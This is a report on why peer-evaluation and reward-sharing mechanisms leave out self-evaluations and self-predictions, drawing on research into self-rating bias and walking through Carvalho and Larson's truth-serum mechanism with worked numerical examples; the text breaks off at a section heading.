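# Why peer-evaluation mechanisms leave out self-evaluations and predictions about oneself

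## What it means to leave out reports about oneself

A peer-evaluation mechanism is a rule that turns participants' reports about one another into grades, shares of a reward, a ranking or a winner. Organisations use such rules where colleagues see work that a manager or teacher does not. *Use and Design of Peer Evaluations for Bonus Allocations* (Grieder and Schuhmacher, 2025) describes how employees' evaluations of one another help managers set annual bonuses at Goldman Sachs, while the company Agility Scales enters them directly into the bonus formula. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2022) lists course grades, telescope time, financial aid and the papacy among the things peers have allocated to one another. Many of these rules let participants report on everyone except themselves, a restriction this report calls self-exclusion. Self-exclusion rests on several separate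 assumptions, and not all of them are safe.

Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev have earned a joint bonus of $12,000 as a team. Each person splits 100 points among the other three according to their contributions.

| Marks from | to Ana | to Ben | to Carla | to Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | – | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Ben | 50 | – | 30 | 20 |
| Carla | 50 | 30 | – | 20 |
| Dev | 40 | 30 | 30 | – |
| Total received | 140 | 100 | 100 | 60 |

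The four rows of marks form the evaluation matrix. Row *i* holds the marks that participant *i* gives, and column *j* holds the marks that participant *j* receives (some authors swap the rows and columns). The cells on the diagonal, where a person's row meets their column, are empty. The team hands out 400 points, so each point is worth $30. Ana receives $4,200, Ben and Carla $3,000 each, and Dev $1,800.

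On the University of Kansas' *Teammate Evaluation Form*, students write their own name on the first line, give themselves no score, and split 100 points among their teammates, with no two teammates getting the same score.

### What Dev thinks he deserves and what he expects to get

A self-evaluation is the mark a participant gives themselves, which would go in a diagonal cell. Suppose Dev spent several nights fixing faults that nobody else noticed. He thinks he did 30 per cent of the work, so his self-evaluation is 30 points out of 100.

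If Dev is asked instead how many points the others will give him, he answers 20 from each, because he knows they never saw the night work. This is a self-prediction, a participant's forecast of the evaluations it will receive from others, and here it is exactly right. It doesn't contradict his self-evaluation, which is his opinion of his own work, because it is his guess about his colleagues' opinions. He could be right about either one and wrong about the other.

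The two reports also differ in how well anyone can check them. Once the marks are in, the designer can measure how far off Dev's forecast of 20 points was. The designer can therefore reward the forecast with a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their highest expected payment when they report what they really believe. There is no such outcome against which to check Dev's claim to 30 per cent. The designer can compare it with what Ana, Ben and Carla think, but their marks are opinions too, and they know less than Dev about the night work.

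Some mechanisms collect forecasts as well as marks. *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (Carvalho and Larson, 2011) describes a mechanism in which each member of a group evaluates the others and predicts how the group will rate each of them. Its worked example has six people and two possible marks, 1 and 2. One member, B, predicts that 80 per cent of the group will give A a 1, and three of the five people who rate A do so. The forecasts fill a second table. Like the table of marks, it has a blank diagonal, because members neither mark themselves nor forecast their own marks.

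### Not asking, not counting, and counting

"No self-evaluation" can describe two quite different designs, and it helps to keep both of them apart from the design that lets self-marks count.

The Kansas form does not include a self-mark. Grieder and Schuhmacher call proposals of this kind "self-excluding" and call those that do include a self-mark "self-including". *Impartial Nominations for a Prize* (Holzman and Moulin, 2013) studies voting rules with the same restriction, under which each member of a group nominates one other member and cannot validly vote for themselves.

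Other designers ask for self-ratings and count them. In *Assessing contributions to group assignments*, Johnston and Miles (2004) had 61 psychology students rate themselves and their groupmates on seven parts of a project. They divided each student's average rating, including the self-rating, by the group's average, then multiplied the student's written report mark by the result. Teachers sometimes switch between designs. *Evaluating Yourself and Your Peers* (Ma, Riener and Xu, 2024) describes a first-year economics course that required students who took part in the peer review to grade themselves along with their group in 2016/17 and 2017/18, then prohibited self-grading in 2018/19.

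A middle option is to ask for a self-mark but keep it out of the calculation of who contributed what. *Learning in teams* (Duzhin, 2019) does this with student projects. Its formula for each student's contribution discards the self-marks, but a separate 5 per cent of the final score depends on how closely all the marks a student submitted, including the self-mark, agree with the contributions the formula produces. A student who boasts cannot raise his own computed contribution and risks losing part of the 5 per cent. The self-mark therefore still affects the grade, but only as a test of the student's reliability as a rater, not as evidence of what he did. The University of Queensland's *Overview of the Buddycheck adjustment factor (Original)* describes a similar check in a team-marking tool, which divides a student's self-mark by the average mark from teammates. A ratio above 1 may mean that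 the student sees more value in the work than the team does, or that the student is trying to game the system. By default, the tool highlights groups where someone's ratio is more than 15 per cent away from 1.

If the marks people give themselves turn out to carry useful information, that is a reason to ask for them, but not by itself a reason to let them affect grades or how money is distributed.

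### Mechanisms and the incentive to misreport

In economics, a mechanism is a rule that takes in everyone's reports and returns an outcome. Carvalho and Larson define it as a function from the full set of reports to a list of shares. The outcome can depend only on what people report, not on what they really think, so the designer has to consider what people will choose to report.

A participant has an incentive to misreport when a false report would benefit them more than a true one. Suppose the bonus form let Dev include himself, and he kept all 100 of his points. If the other rows stayed the same, he would hold 160 of the 400 points and be paid $4,800 instead of $1,800. Duzhin calls the version in which everyone may include themselves "pie-to-all", and the best strategy is to keep the whole pie. If all four do this, each ends up with 100 points and $3,000, and the matrix no longer shows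 who did what.

Leaving the diagonal blank makes this lie impossible. The rule in the bonus example goes further because it is impartial, meaning that no participant's report can change their own outcome. Dev always gives out 100 points, none to himself, and the total stays at 400 whatever he writes. Holzman and Moulin credit the idea of impartiality to earlier work by de Clippel, Moulin and Tideman on dividing money among partners. They explain its appeal by distinguishing each person's selfish interest in winning from their disinterested opinion about which of the others deserves to win. If a report cannot affect the reporter's own chances, the selfish interest gives them no reason to misreport that opinion.

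Incentive compatibility is a different property. A mechanism is incentive-compatible when telling the truth is each participant's best choice, provided that the others tell the truth. Authors differ over whether "best" allows ties. Duzhin's 2019 version required only that lying not raise one's score, while the published version, *Learning in Teams* (2023), required that lying lower it. Under an impartial rule, a participant's reports don't affect their own score, so the rule always meets the weaker definition and never the stricter one. Under the bonus rule above, for example, Dev could fill in his row at random and still collect $1,800. *Sharing a Reward Based on Peer Evaluations* (Carvalho and Larson, 2010) proposed essentially the same rule but found it inadequate, because participants have no direct reason to lie and no reason to tell the truth either, which leaves the rule open to side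 deals.

De Clippel, Moulin and Tideman treated self-exclusion and impartiality as separate requirements. As *The fair reward problem* (2019) summarises their approach, self-exclusion means that partners give input only about the others, and impartiality means that no partner can affect his own share. Self-exclusion does not guarantee impartiality, because under many rules a participant can still gain by marking down a rival. Nor is it necessary for impartiality, since a designer could add self-marks to the bonus form and discard them unread without changing anyone's incentives.

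### The argument for exclusion

The rule resembles an old legal maxim, *nemo judex in causa sua* (no one may be judge in their own case), which goes back to Roman law. Ma and colleagues open their study of student grading with it. Madison (1787) defended the maxim in *Federalist 10* on the grounds that a man's interest "would certainly bias his judgment, and, not improbably, corrupt his integrity". A mechanism may be able to deal with honest mistakes caused by bias but not with dishonesty, or the reverse.

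Carvalho and Larson (2011) ask for neither self-evaluations nor self-predictions "to avoid a biased self-judgment". They don't prove that the bias exists or that excluding these reports is the right response to it. Later in the paper, they cite reports of inflated self-evaluations under an earlier scheme for rating student teams, and they expect the problem to be worse where people must share one fixed reward.

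There is a better defence for excluding self-evaluations. The proof that people benefit from telling the truth relies on the marks a person receives not depending on anything that person reports. If self-evaluations counted towards those marks, that step would fail. This defence does not cover self-predictions, because Dev's forecast that his colleagues will give him 20 points each adds nothing to the points he receives. "Self-judgment" is also an odd description of a guess about what other people will write.

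The full case for self-exclusion needs more than the one clause. What follows is a reconstruction of it, in four premises, and not a quotation from any of these authors:

1. Self-reports are biased.
2. The mechanism cannot remove that bias by other means.
3. The remaining reports are informative enough to do the job.
4. Leaving self-reports out does not distort the remaining ones.

If all four hold, a designer loses little by leaving out participants' reports about themselves and avoids a real error. The case for leaving them out weakens if any one of the four fails, and how it weakens depends on which one.

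Bias alone would not justify leaving out self-reports if the designer could correct for it. If everyone overrated themselves by exactly ten points, the designer could subtract ten and keep the information. Olckers and Walsh sort the known defences against manipulation into impartial rules, audits that detect and punish it, and rewards for truthful reports. Audits and rewards both allow the designer to ask people about themselves. Madison's distinction matters here because a well-designed reward can remove the reason to lie, but a person who sincerely overrates herself will report that belief truthfully and collect the reward, leaving the error in the data.

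How much information remains depends on the size of the group. Leaving out self-evaluations removes *n* of the *n*² possible marks, which is a quarter of them in a team of four and one in a hundred in a group of a hundred. In a team of two that splits points, no information remains, because each member must give all 100 points to the other and the result is an equal split whoever did the work. Leaving out self-evaluations also loses what only the participant knows, such as Dev's nights of repairs, and adding more colleagues would not recover it if none of them was there.

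Leaving out self-reports can also distort the result, even when the remaining reports contain enough information to get it right. Duzhin's example is a team of three in which one student did half the work and the other two did a quarter each. Each student honestly divides one pie between the other two, and the strongest student ends up with 4/9 of the credit, about 44 per cent. The true shares could be worked out from the marks, since both teammates report that this student did twice as much as the third member, and the student reports that the two teammates did equal amounts, but averaging loses this information. Rater generosity, meaning how high a participant's marks run on average, causes a related problem. On a scale without a fixed total, a generous rater raises everyone's score except his own. Johnston and Miles cite this as Goldfinch's argument for including self-marks. Ng and Sun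 (2003) show that excluding self-marks can even place B above A when everyone, including B, rates A higher.

Carvalho and Larson treat the claim that self-reports are biased as too obvious to need support. But it combines two claims, that people misjudge their own contribution and that they misjudge what others will say about it. Dev may well be overrating his nights of repairs, but he predicted exactly what marks his colleagues would give him. Evidence that people overrate their own work therefore doesn't show whether they can predict the marks others will give them.

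## How people misjudge themselves and how others will rate them

The first premise in the case for self-exclusion was that self-reports are biased. The person may be lying or mistaken. Suppose Dev did 22 per cent of the team's work but writes 30 on the form. If he knows the true figure and writes 30 because points are worth money, his inflation is strategic. If he believes he did 30 per cent, because he remembers every night he spent on repairs but few of the afternoons his colleagues worked, he is making a sincere error.

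A reward for honesty can remove only the bias that comes from strategic lying, so a designer needs to know how much bias would remain if people had nothing to gain by lying.

### Ratings of one's own work

Ross and Sicoly found in *Egocentric Biases in Availability and Attribution* (1979) that people tend to overestimate their share of joint work. An observer can detect this without knowing who did what, because true shares add up to 100 per cent. If four teammates' claims add up to 130 per cent, together they have overclaimed by 30 points.

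*On the genesis of inflated (and deflated) judgments of responsibility* traces the error to what people pay attention to. In three studies, people who estimated their own share concentrated on what they had done and gave less thought to their collaborators. This makes people claim too much when everyone has contributed a great deal. When nobody has contributed much, they claim too little, because each person notices how little he did and overlooks that the others did no more. The members' claims could therefore add up to 130 per cent for a hectic project and 80 per cent for a neglected chore, without anyone trying to deceive.

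Ratings of job performance give a better idea of how large the bias is. *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings* (2009), a meta-analysis, pools results from 128 samples of workers who rated themselves and were also rated by their supervisors. In the Western samples, which covered 35,417 people, self-ratings were on average 0.32 standard deviations higher than supervisors' ratings. If both sets of ratings follow a bell curve with the same spread, the average self-rating is higher than about 63 per cent of supervisors' ratings. The gap depended on the setting, the scale's format and what the scale asked about.

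In the same meta-analysis, the correlation between self-ratings and supervisors' ratings was only .22, or .34 after a statistical correction, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. This weak correlation is a separate problem from inflation, because if all employees raised their self-ratings by the same amount, the average would rise but the correlation would not change.

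The weak correlation doesn't show that the employees, rather than the supervisors, are wrong. Self-ratings agree about as weakly with peers' ratings, and supervisors and peers agree only moderately. Some of the disagreement may come from work the supervisor never saw, such as Dev's repairs.

### Marks that decide a prize

Workplace ratings rarely show whether an inflated rating is a lie. This is easier to tell in laboratory contests, because the researchers control what the players stand to gain. *Peer Evaluation Tournaments* (Dufwenberg, Görlitz and Gravert, 2024) reports a contest in which 140 people, in groups of five, had three minutes to list unusual uses for a sheet of paper. Each player then rated the originality of all five lists, including their own, from 0 to 10. The player with the highest total won 500 Swedish kronor, about $50, and the others received 50 kronor each.

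A player who cared only about winning would give themselves 10 points and everyone else 0. Only eight players, or 5.7 per cent, did this. On average, players gave themselves 7.14 points and their rivals 4.32. Had everyone marked accurately, the two averages would have matched, because each sheet was marked by its owner and four rivals. The gap of 2.8 points combines the extra points players gave themselves with the points they withheld from rivals. Dufwenberg and colleagues attribute the players' restraint to a dislike of looking like cheats. Nobody saw anyone else's marks, but all the players had read the winner's answers and could judge whether the winner deserved to win.

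The researchers also acknowledge that players who give themselves high marks may sincerely overrate their answers. A variation in the experiment helps distinguish this from cheating. In half of the sessions, the experimenters told players before the marking that everyone would later see each player's objective creativity score, which was based on how many ideas the player had and how varied and rare they were. The score did not affect who won.

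In *Gender Differences in Performance Evaluations*, Görlitz and Sels (2025) found that, without the announcement, men gave themselves 8.04 points and women gave themselves 6.67, although their objective scores were similar. Men rated themselves 4.6 points above the average mark they gave their rivals, while women rated themselves 2.2 points above. With the announcement, these margins were similar, at 2.4 points for men and 2.7 for women.

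Players had not seen the objective scores when they filled in their marks, so the announcement told them nothing new about how good their answers were. It mostly changed what they could write without embarrassment. The fall of about two points in the men's margin therefore looks strategic. The remaining margin, around 2.5 points for both sexes, could be sincere, or it could be exaggeration that players still thought they could get away with. At least some players knew they were exaggerating, and one explained afterwards, "I gave myself a 10. (Not fair)".

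The two-point estimate is rough because each version of the contest ran in only seven sessions. Players in the two versions also differed in how justifiable they said cheating was. When Görlitz and Sels controlled for this difference, the change in the gap between men's and women's margins was no longer statistically significant.

Warning people about sincere bias may do little to remove it, because a person who accepts that self-ratings are generally inflated can still think his own is fair. Pronin, Lin and Ross, in *The Bias Blind Spot*, found that people see biases in others much more readily than in themselves. Their participants rated themselves as less subject to various biases than the "average American", their classmates or fellow airport travellers.

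### The same score described differently

People differ in how much they flatter themselves. *The Gender Gap in Self-Promotion* (Exley and Kessler, 2022) reports experiments with over 4,000 online participants and over 10,000 school-aged young people, in which women described their performance on maths and science tasks less favourably than men did. In one experiment, workers took a test and then rated, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that they had performed well. A potential employer would see one of their self-assessments before deciding whether to hire them and what to pay. The average man answered 61 and the average woman 46, and a difference in test performance did not explain the gap (World Economic Forum, *This is the gender gap in self-promotion*, 2020). Workers who described themselves more favourably got more job offers and earned more.

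The gap between men's and women's self-evaluations remained when they had no incentive to promote themselves, so it doesn't seem to be only a difference in willingness to exaggerate for money. In an earlier version of the paper, Exley and Kessler (2020) reported that men and women who had performed equally well still described their performance differently after learning exactly how well they had done, in absolute terms and compared with others.

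Self-ratings can differ even when people are honest and know how well they performed, because people have different standards. Two people can agree that they each answered 12 of 20 questions correctly and disagree about whether that counts as doing well. A mechanism that let self-ratings affect pay would pay more to the one with the more generous standard.

The experiments don't establish that women underrated themselves, because the women's 46 could be closer than the men's 61 to the rating an impartial judge would have given. The gap also depends on the task, and Exley and Kessler found no gap on a task that people associate more with women.

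### Forecasts of what others will decide

The largest test of self-predictions comes from NeurIPS 2021, a leading peer-reviewed machine-learning conference. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, asked authors to estimate the percentage chance that the conference would accept each of their papers. The researchers told them to forecast the decision regardless of their own view of the paper's quality, and mentioned that the conference had accepted about 21 per cent of submissions over the previous four years.

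The survey collected 9,907 forecasts, covering 6,278 of the 9,034 submitted papers. The median forecast was a 70 per cent chance of acceptance and the mean was 67.7 per cent, but the conference accepted only 25.8 per cent of papers. Authors gave forecasts for only about a quarter of the possible author-paper pairs. Only 27 per cent of those forecasts were for accepted papers, so the optimism cannot be explained by authors responding mainly about unusually strong papers.

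Authors had little reason to exaggerate, because the organisers told them that their answers would not affect the decisions and that reviewers and co-authors would not see them. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that some authors may still have inflated their forecasts in case they leaked to reviewers. But if most of the forecasts were sincere, paying authors to be honest would not have corrected them.

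The Brier score, which the researchers used to measure accuracy, shows why. It is a proper scoring rule that charges a forecaster the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. An author who believes the chance of acceptance is *p* and reports *r* expects to lose

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*²

An author's expected loss is smallest when the probability she reports, *r*, equals the probability she believes, *p*. If she believes her chance is 70 per cent, she expects to lose 0.21 by reporting 70 per cent and 0.41 by reporting 25 per cent, so she reports 70. If her real chance is 25 per cent, her average loss will be 0.39, whereas it would have been 0.19 had she reported 25. The scoring rule therefore leads her to report her belief honestly even when that belief is inaccurate.

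The authors' scores were close to that example. After adjusting for seniority and region, the average loss was 0.40 for men and 0.44 for women. Authors the conference invited to review papers did better, averaging 0.36, and those invited to oversee reviewers averaged 0.33. Even they would have done much better by writing 25 per cent for every paper.

The forecasts were somewhat informative. When an author had two papers and the conference accepted only one, the author had given the accepted paper the higher forecast about two-thirds of the time. Some of the wrong forecasts reflect inconsistent reviewing. When the conference sent a sample of papers to two independent committees, the committees reached different decisions on 23 per cent of them.

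Rastogi and colleagues also asked authors to rank their own papers by scientific contribution, so each person's self-evaluation can be compared with their self-prediction. When an author ranked two papers differently and also gave them different forecasts, the higher-ranked paper had the higher forecast 92.6 per cent of the time. In the other 7.4 per cent of pairs, authors expected reviewers to prefer the paper they considered weaker. People can therefore distinguish the two questions, as Dev does when he claims 30 per cent and predicts 20 points, but their answers usually agree. This could be because authors base their forecasts on their own opinion of the work, in which case a bias in the opinion would carry over to the forecast. It could also be because they expect competent reviewers to agree with them.

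Predicting marks from three people one works with is more like predicting a supervisor's rating than predicting a decision by anonymous reviewers. Researchers sometimes ask employees how their supervisor would rate them and use the answer in place of the supervisor's rating, assuming it will be less inflated than an ordinary self-rating. *Too good to be true?* (Cho, Berry and colleagues, 2023) pooled the studies that had collected both the guess and the real rating, of which there were 26 according to Harris's *Supervisor Ratings*. Cho and colleagues concluded that the guesses are generally not a viable substitute. The guesses were especially poor for "citizenship performance", such as helping colleagues and showing consideration for them, which team-marking forms often try to capture.

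*Consensus and meta-accuracy in self-managing work groups* reports more encouraging results from undergraduates who worked together on a task, rated one another and estimated the ratings they had received. Their estimates were somewhat accurate after only thirty minutes of work. The estimates could still be heavily biased, because a student can know which teammates think well of him and still guess two points too high for each.

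The NeurIPS forecasts somewhat support Carvalho and Larson's decision to exclude self-predictions. Even people who knew the past acceptance rate made large errors, and most of their forecasts were too high. Forecasts in a small team may not err in the same direction, though. A person who wrongly believes his colleagues dislike him will underestimate how they will rate him.

### Subtracting the bias

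Subtracting a known bias from self-reports soon fails when participants inflate them strategically, because a participant who knows that the designer will subtract three points can add three more, up to the top of the scale. The correction has a better chance when people are sincerely mistaken, since they don't adjust their reports to offset it, but it works only if everyone errs by about the same amount.

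Subtracting the average error would not have corrected authors' forecasts of their own papers' chances of acceptance at NeurIPS. The mean forecast was about 42 percentage points too high. Forecasts above 35 per cent had no relationship with the acceptance rate, so papers with forecasts of 40 and 90 per cent had about the same chance, but subtracting 42 points would have changed those forecasts to minus 2 and 48. Forecasts up to 35 per cent were already close to the real rates, so the subtraction would have turned an accurate forecast of 20 per cent into minus 22.

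Subtracting the same amount from everyone's self-marks would not correct them in the creativity contest either. Without the announcement, men's self-marks were 1.4 points higher than women's for similar work, and that difference would remain. Separate corrections for men and women would still be wrong for anyone who differed from their group's average, and would have introduced a new error in the sessions where the announcement had already closed the gap.

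Bias may also vary with ability. An earlier version of the contest study, Dufwenberg, Görlitz and Gravert's *Peer Evaluation Tournaments* (2023), compared players' marks with the objective scores and found that the best performers distorted their marks least. This is partly because a player who deserves a 9 can add only one point to his own mark. Deducting the same amount from every player's own mark would therefore take too much from the strongest players.

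A designer could instead use earlier rounds to estimate a separate correction for each person. That works only if each person's bias stays fairly stable, and *What you think and what I think* (Babik, Singh and colleagues, 2015) gives reason to doubt that it does. The study followed 435 students who repeatedly assessed their own work and one another's. The gap between self-marks and peer marks did not shrink with experience, and some students moved further from their peers' opinion over time.

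Estimating the correction from the current round doesn't help either. The designer would have to compare Dev's self-mark with his colleagues' marks to see how much he overrates himself. If Dev claims 30 and they give him 20, the estimated bias is 10, and subtracting it from his claim just gives the colleagues' mark of 20 again. This discards whatever Dev knew about the night work.

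## A reward-sharing mechanism that uses neither kind of self-report

A designer who cannot subtract the bias from self-reports can stop collecting them and try to make people's reports about one another honest. Carvalho and Larson's 2011 mechanism does this by rewarding each participant, or "agent", partly for the marks they receive and partly for how honest their reports about the others appear to be.

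The worked example has six agents, A to F, who share a reward of 1,000. Each agent gives every other agent a whole-number mark from 1 to *M*, where *M* is 2 in the example. Each agent also predicts, for every other agent, what proportion of that agent's raters will give each mark.

### How marks become money

The six agents report these marks:

| Marks from | to A | to B | to C | to D | to E | to F | Row total | Scaled mark for F |
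|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 142.86 |
| B | 1 | – | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 250.00 |
| C | 1 | 2 | – | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 285.71 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 2 | – | 1 | 2 | 8 | 250.00 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | – | 2 | 9 | 222.22 |
| F | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | – | 8 | – |

The mechanism first scales each row so that it adds up to the whole reward, *V*:

scaled mark from *i* to *j* = *V* × (mark from *i* to *j*) ÷ (total of all *i*'s marks)

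A 2 from C is worth 285.71 and a 2 from E only 222.22, because E gave more 2s. The mechanism then adds up the scaled marks each agent receives and divides by the number of agents, *n*. For F this gives

(142.86 + 250.00 + 285.71 + 250.00 + 222.22) ÷ 6 = 191.80

F has only five raters, but the mechanism divides by six because there are six rows of 1,000 each. The payouts therefore total exactly 1,000, whereas dividing by five would make them total 1,200.

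Every term in this sum comes from another agent's row, as does the total that scales it, so none of F's own marks affect the result. If F gave everyone else a 1, its row would become five equal amounts of 200, which would shift money among A, B, C, D and E but leave F with 191.80. This part of the share is therefore impartial, but as with the bonus rule for Ana's team, F has no reason to mark carefully.

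### Rewarding answers that are more common than expected

Carvalho and Larson add a score from the Bayesian truth serum to give agents a reason to be honest. Drazen Prelec published the serum in 2004 for questions whose answers nobody can check. Respondents choose an answer and predict how everyone will answer. Carvalho and Larson treat "What mark does A deserve?" as one such question, and everyone except A answers it.

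Suppose agent *i* gives agent *j* the mark *k*. Write *f*ₖ for the fraction of *j*'s raters who give that mark, *g*ₖ for their average forecast of that fraction, and *p*ₖ for *i*'s own forecast. Agent *i*'s score on the question about *j* is

ln(*f*ₖ ÷ *g*ₖ) + Σ *f*ₕ ln(*p*ₕ ÷ *f*ₕ)

where the sum runs over every possible mark *h*. The average *g*ₖ is a geometric mean, so a single forecast near zero can pull it down a long way.

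The term before the plus sign is the information score, which rewards raters for giving marks that are more common than the raters predicted. If half the raters give A a 2 when the average forecast was 25 per cent, each of those raters scores ln 2, or 0.69. If the average forecast was 75 per cent, each scores −0.41.

The sum after the plus sign is the prediction score, which is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other. In a large group, where one agent's mark hardly changes the fractions, this score works as a proper scoring rule.

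Rewarding forecasts is straightforward, but it is less obvious why the information score should make people mark honestly. Suppose that in a large group an unknown fraction θ thinks A deserves a 2, and that every value of θ from 0 to 1 initially seems equally likely. An agent's own opinion is evidence about θ. By Bayes' rule, an agent who thinks A deserves a 2 now expects two-thirds of the group to agree, while an agent who thinks A deserves a 1 expects only a third of the group to say 2. If everyone is honest, the average forecast of 2s is

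(2/3)^θ × (1/3)^(1 − θ)

An agent who favours a 2 expects this average to be too low, because it includes the forecasts of agents who favour a 1. Averaged over its beliefs about θ, the agent's expected information score is 0.14 if it reports a 2 and −0.63 if it reports a 1. The same reasoning applies in reverse to an agent who favours a 1. Each agent therefore expects to score higher by reporting its real opinion, even if it thinks it is in the minority.

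Carvalho and Larson link this to the false consensus effect, people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their views. In the example, though, an agent only has to treat its own opinion as one piece of evidence about what the group thinks, which doesn't require overestimating anything.

F's scores in the six-agent example are as follows, with the two parts worked out from the reported marks and forecasts:

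| F's report on | Mark from F | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.68 | −0.10 | 0.58 |
| B | 2 | 0.36 | −1.56 | −1.19 |
| C | 1 | −0.10 | −0.08 | −0.18 |
| D | 2 | −0.11 | 0.00 | −0.11 |
| E | 1 | 0.09 | −0.20 | −0.11 |

F does well on A, because 40 per cent of A's raters gave a 2 when everyone had forecast 20 per cent. It does badly on B, because it forecast that 80 per cent of raters would give B a 1 and all five gave a 2. F's average score is −0.21. The mechanism multiplies this by a weight, α, which is 100 in the example, and adds it to the amount from received marks:

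191.80 + 100 × (−0.21) = 170.80

Without rounding the score first, F's share is 171.26, which is the figure to compare with the calculations below.

In Prelec's original version, with equal weight on the two parts, everyone's scores on a question add up to zero, so the scores move money between agents without changing the total. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), who use the serum to train language models in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, note that the scores add up to zero whatever people report. Carvalho and Larson's version differs slightly because they move all frequencies and forecasts a little away from 0 and 1 to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. In the example, this adjustment, with their coefficient ε of 0.01, makes the unrounded shares add up to about 1,002.

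### What the proof assumes

Carvalho and Larson prove that honesty is each agent's strictly best choice when the others are honest. They assume that agents try to maximise their expected shares, that they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and that an agent's opinion of one colleague gives no information about its opinion of another. They also assume that two agents hold the same beliefs about a colleague's marks exactly when they have the same opinion of that colleague.

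The proof also needs a common prior, meaning that before forming an opinion of A, all the agents have the same beliefs about how A's marks are likely to be distributed. The designer doesn't have to know those beliefs. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) explains that this is the serum's advantage over peer prediction, a similar method that asks one question instead of two but requires the designer to know the prior. Collecting forecasts also makes it easy to check whether people share a prior, although the review found no study that reported doing so.

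The agents in the worked example would fail such a check. All five of B's raters gave B a 2, so under the assumptions they should all have made the same forecast. Three of them forecast that 100 per cent of the marks would be 2s, D forecast 80 per cent and F forecast 20 per cent. The example shows how to calculate the shares, but its agents do not satisfy the proof's assumptions.

Carvalho and Larson's most stringent assumption, by their own account, is that the population is large enough that one agent's mark does not noticeably change how common that mark is. In a group of six, each agent gives a fifth of the marks a colleague receives, which can make lying profitable.

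Suppose F gives B a 1 instead of a 2 and does not change its forecast. The share of B's raters who give a 1 rises from zero to 20 per cent, well above the average forecast of about 3 per cent. F has made its own answer surprisingly common, and its score for B rises from −1.19 to 1.14. In a large group with the same pattern of reports, a single 1 would leave the share of 1s close to zero, and F's information score for it would be about −1.76.

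If F gives all five colleagues a 1, its average score rises from −0.21 to 0.29 and its final share rises from 171.26 to 220.46, although the marks it receives haven't changed. F couldn't have been sure of this gain in advance, because it doesn't see the others' reports, but honesty is still not reliably the best choice in a group this small.

The authors suggest keeping *M* at or below √(*n* − 2), which would require at least 102 agents for marks from 1 to 10. Six agents with two possible marks are exactly at this limit, so the rule doesn't prevent F from gaining by lying.

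In simulations of groups of 5 to 150 agents, the mechanism slightly overspent when the group was small compared with the number of possible marks. The paper attributes this to group size, but the overspending comes from the adjustment for zeros, which matters more when few people use each mark. Without that adjustment, the scores add up to zero in a group of any size. The simulated agents always told the truth, so the simulations cannot show whether small groups give people a reason to lie.

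Carvalho, who developed the mechanism in his thesis *Sharing Rewards Based on Subjective Opinions* (2010), is more optimistic about small groups. He points to earlier uses of the serum with as few as 13 people and argues that a balanced spread of marks matters more than group size. F's lie about B worked so well partly because nobody else had given B a 1, which supports his point about balance. But a designer cannot guarantee balance, because honest raters will agree when a colleague is plainly good or plainly bad. Later designers developed versions of the serum for small groups. According to Mytsyk and colleagues, the earliest worked only for questions with two possible answers, and a later one allowed more.

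Even in a large group, honesty may not be the only equilibrium, meaning a set of reports where nobody can do better by changing only their own. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) restates Prelec's result that the average information score is higher when everyone tells the truth than in any other equilibrium. Carvalho and Larson's agents don't benefit from this as a group, because the group's information and prediction scores add up to roughly zero however its members report. If everyone gave 2s and forecast only 2s, each would score zero, which is also about the average score of an honest group.

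### What F would gain by marking itself

Suppose the form now lets F mark itself, and F privately thinks it deserves a 1. The self-mark joins F's row, so the mechanism scales it along with F's other marks and adds it to what F receives. These are the amounts F gets from received marks, before its truth-telling score:

| What F reports | F's scaled self-mark | F's amount from marks |
|---|---|---|
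| No self-mark | – | 191.80 |
| Honest marks for the others, 1 for itself | 111.11 | 210.32 |
| Honest marks for the others, 2 for itself | 200.00 | 225.13 |
| 1 for everyone else, 2 for itself | 285.71 | 239.42 |

If F gives itself the top mark and everyone else the lowest, it gets 47.62 more than it would without a self-mark and 29.10 more than it would by marking everyone, including itself, honestly. The 29.10 comes entirely from changes within F's own row, so it doesn't depend on whether the others mark themselves too. If all six agents marked the way F does, each would receive 166.67 from marks.

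A wider scale makes the lie more profitable. With marks from 1 to 10, F could give itself 10 and each colleague 1. It would keep two-thirds of its row, which would add 111.11 to its share.

The truth serum does not reliably prevent this. F can raise its self-mark from 1 to 2 and gain 14.81 without affecting its truth-telling score, because the serum scores only F's reports about others. Scoring the self-mark too would not restore the proof of honesty, which relies on F's reports not affecting the marks it receives. F might accept a lower truth-telling score in return for more money from marks.

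F gains another 14.29 from marks by marking the others down, but the serum can lower its score for this, because F has to lie about A, B and D, whom it honestly rates 2. If each lie lowered F's expected score by 0.77, as in the large-group example, F would lose about 46 at a weight of 100, more than it gains from marks. In the six-agent group, as shown above, these three lies happen to raise F's score. Together with the gain from the self-mark, this raises F's final share from 171.26 to 268.08.

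A weight of 100 also has a drawback, because truth-telling scores can be negative and a high enough weight can leave an agent owing money. Carvalho and Larson prove that no share can fall below zero if

α ≤ *V* ÷ (2*Mn* ln(*M* ÷ ε))

In the example, this limit is about 7.9. At that weight, F would lose only about 3.6 from the three lies, less than the 14.29 F gains from them.

The limit allows for the worst possible set of reports, so higher weights may rarely produce negative shares in practice. In the paper's simulations with 100 honest agents and marks from 1 to 10, no share was negative at weights up to 50, and 8 of the 10,000 shares were negative at a weight of 100. A designer who wants to guarantee that no share is negative has to accept a weak incentive for honesty. The incentive must be weaker still to also guarantee that an agent everyone marks above a colleague is paid more than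 that colleague.

### Why F does not forecast its own marks

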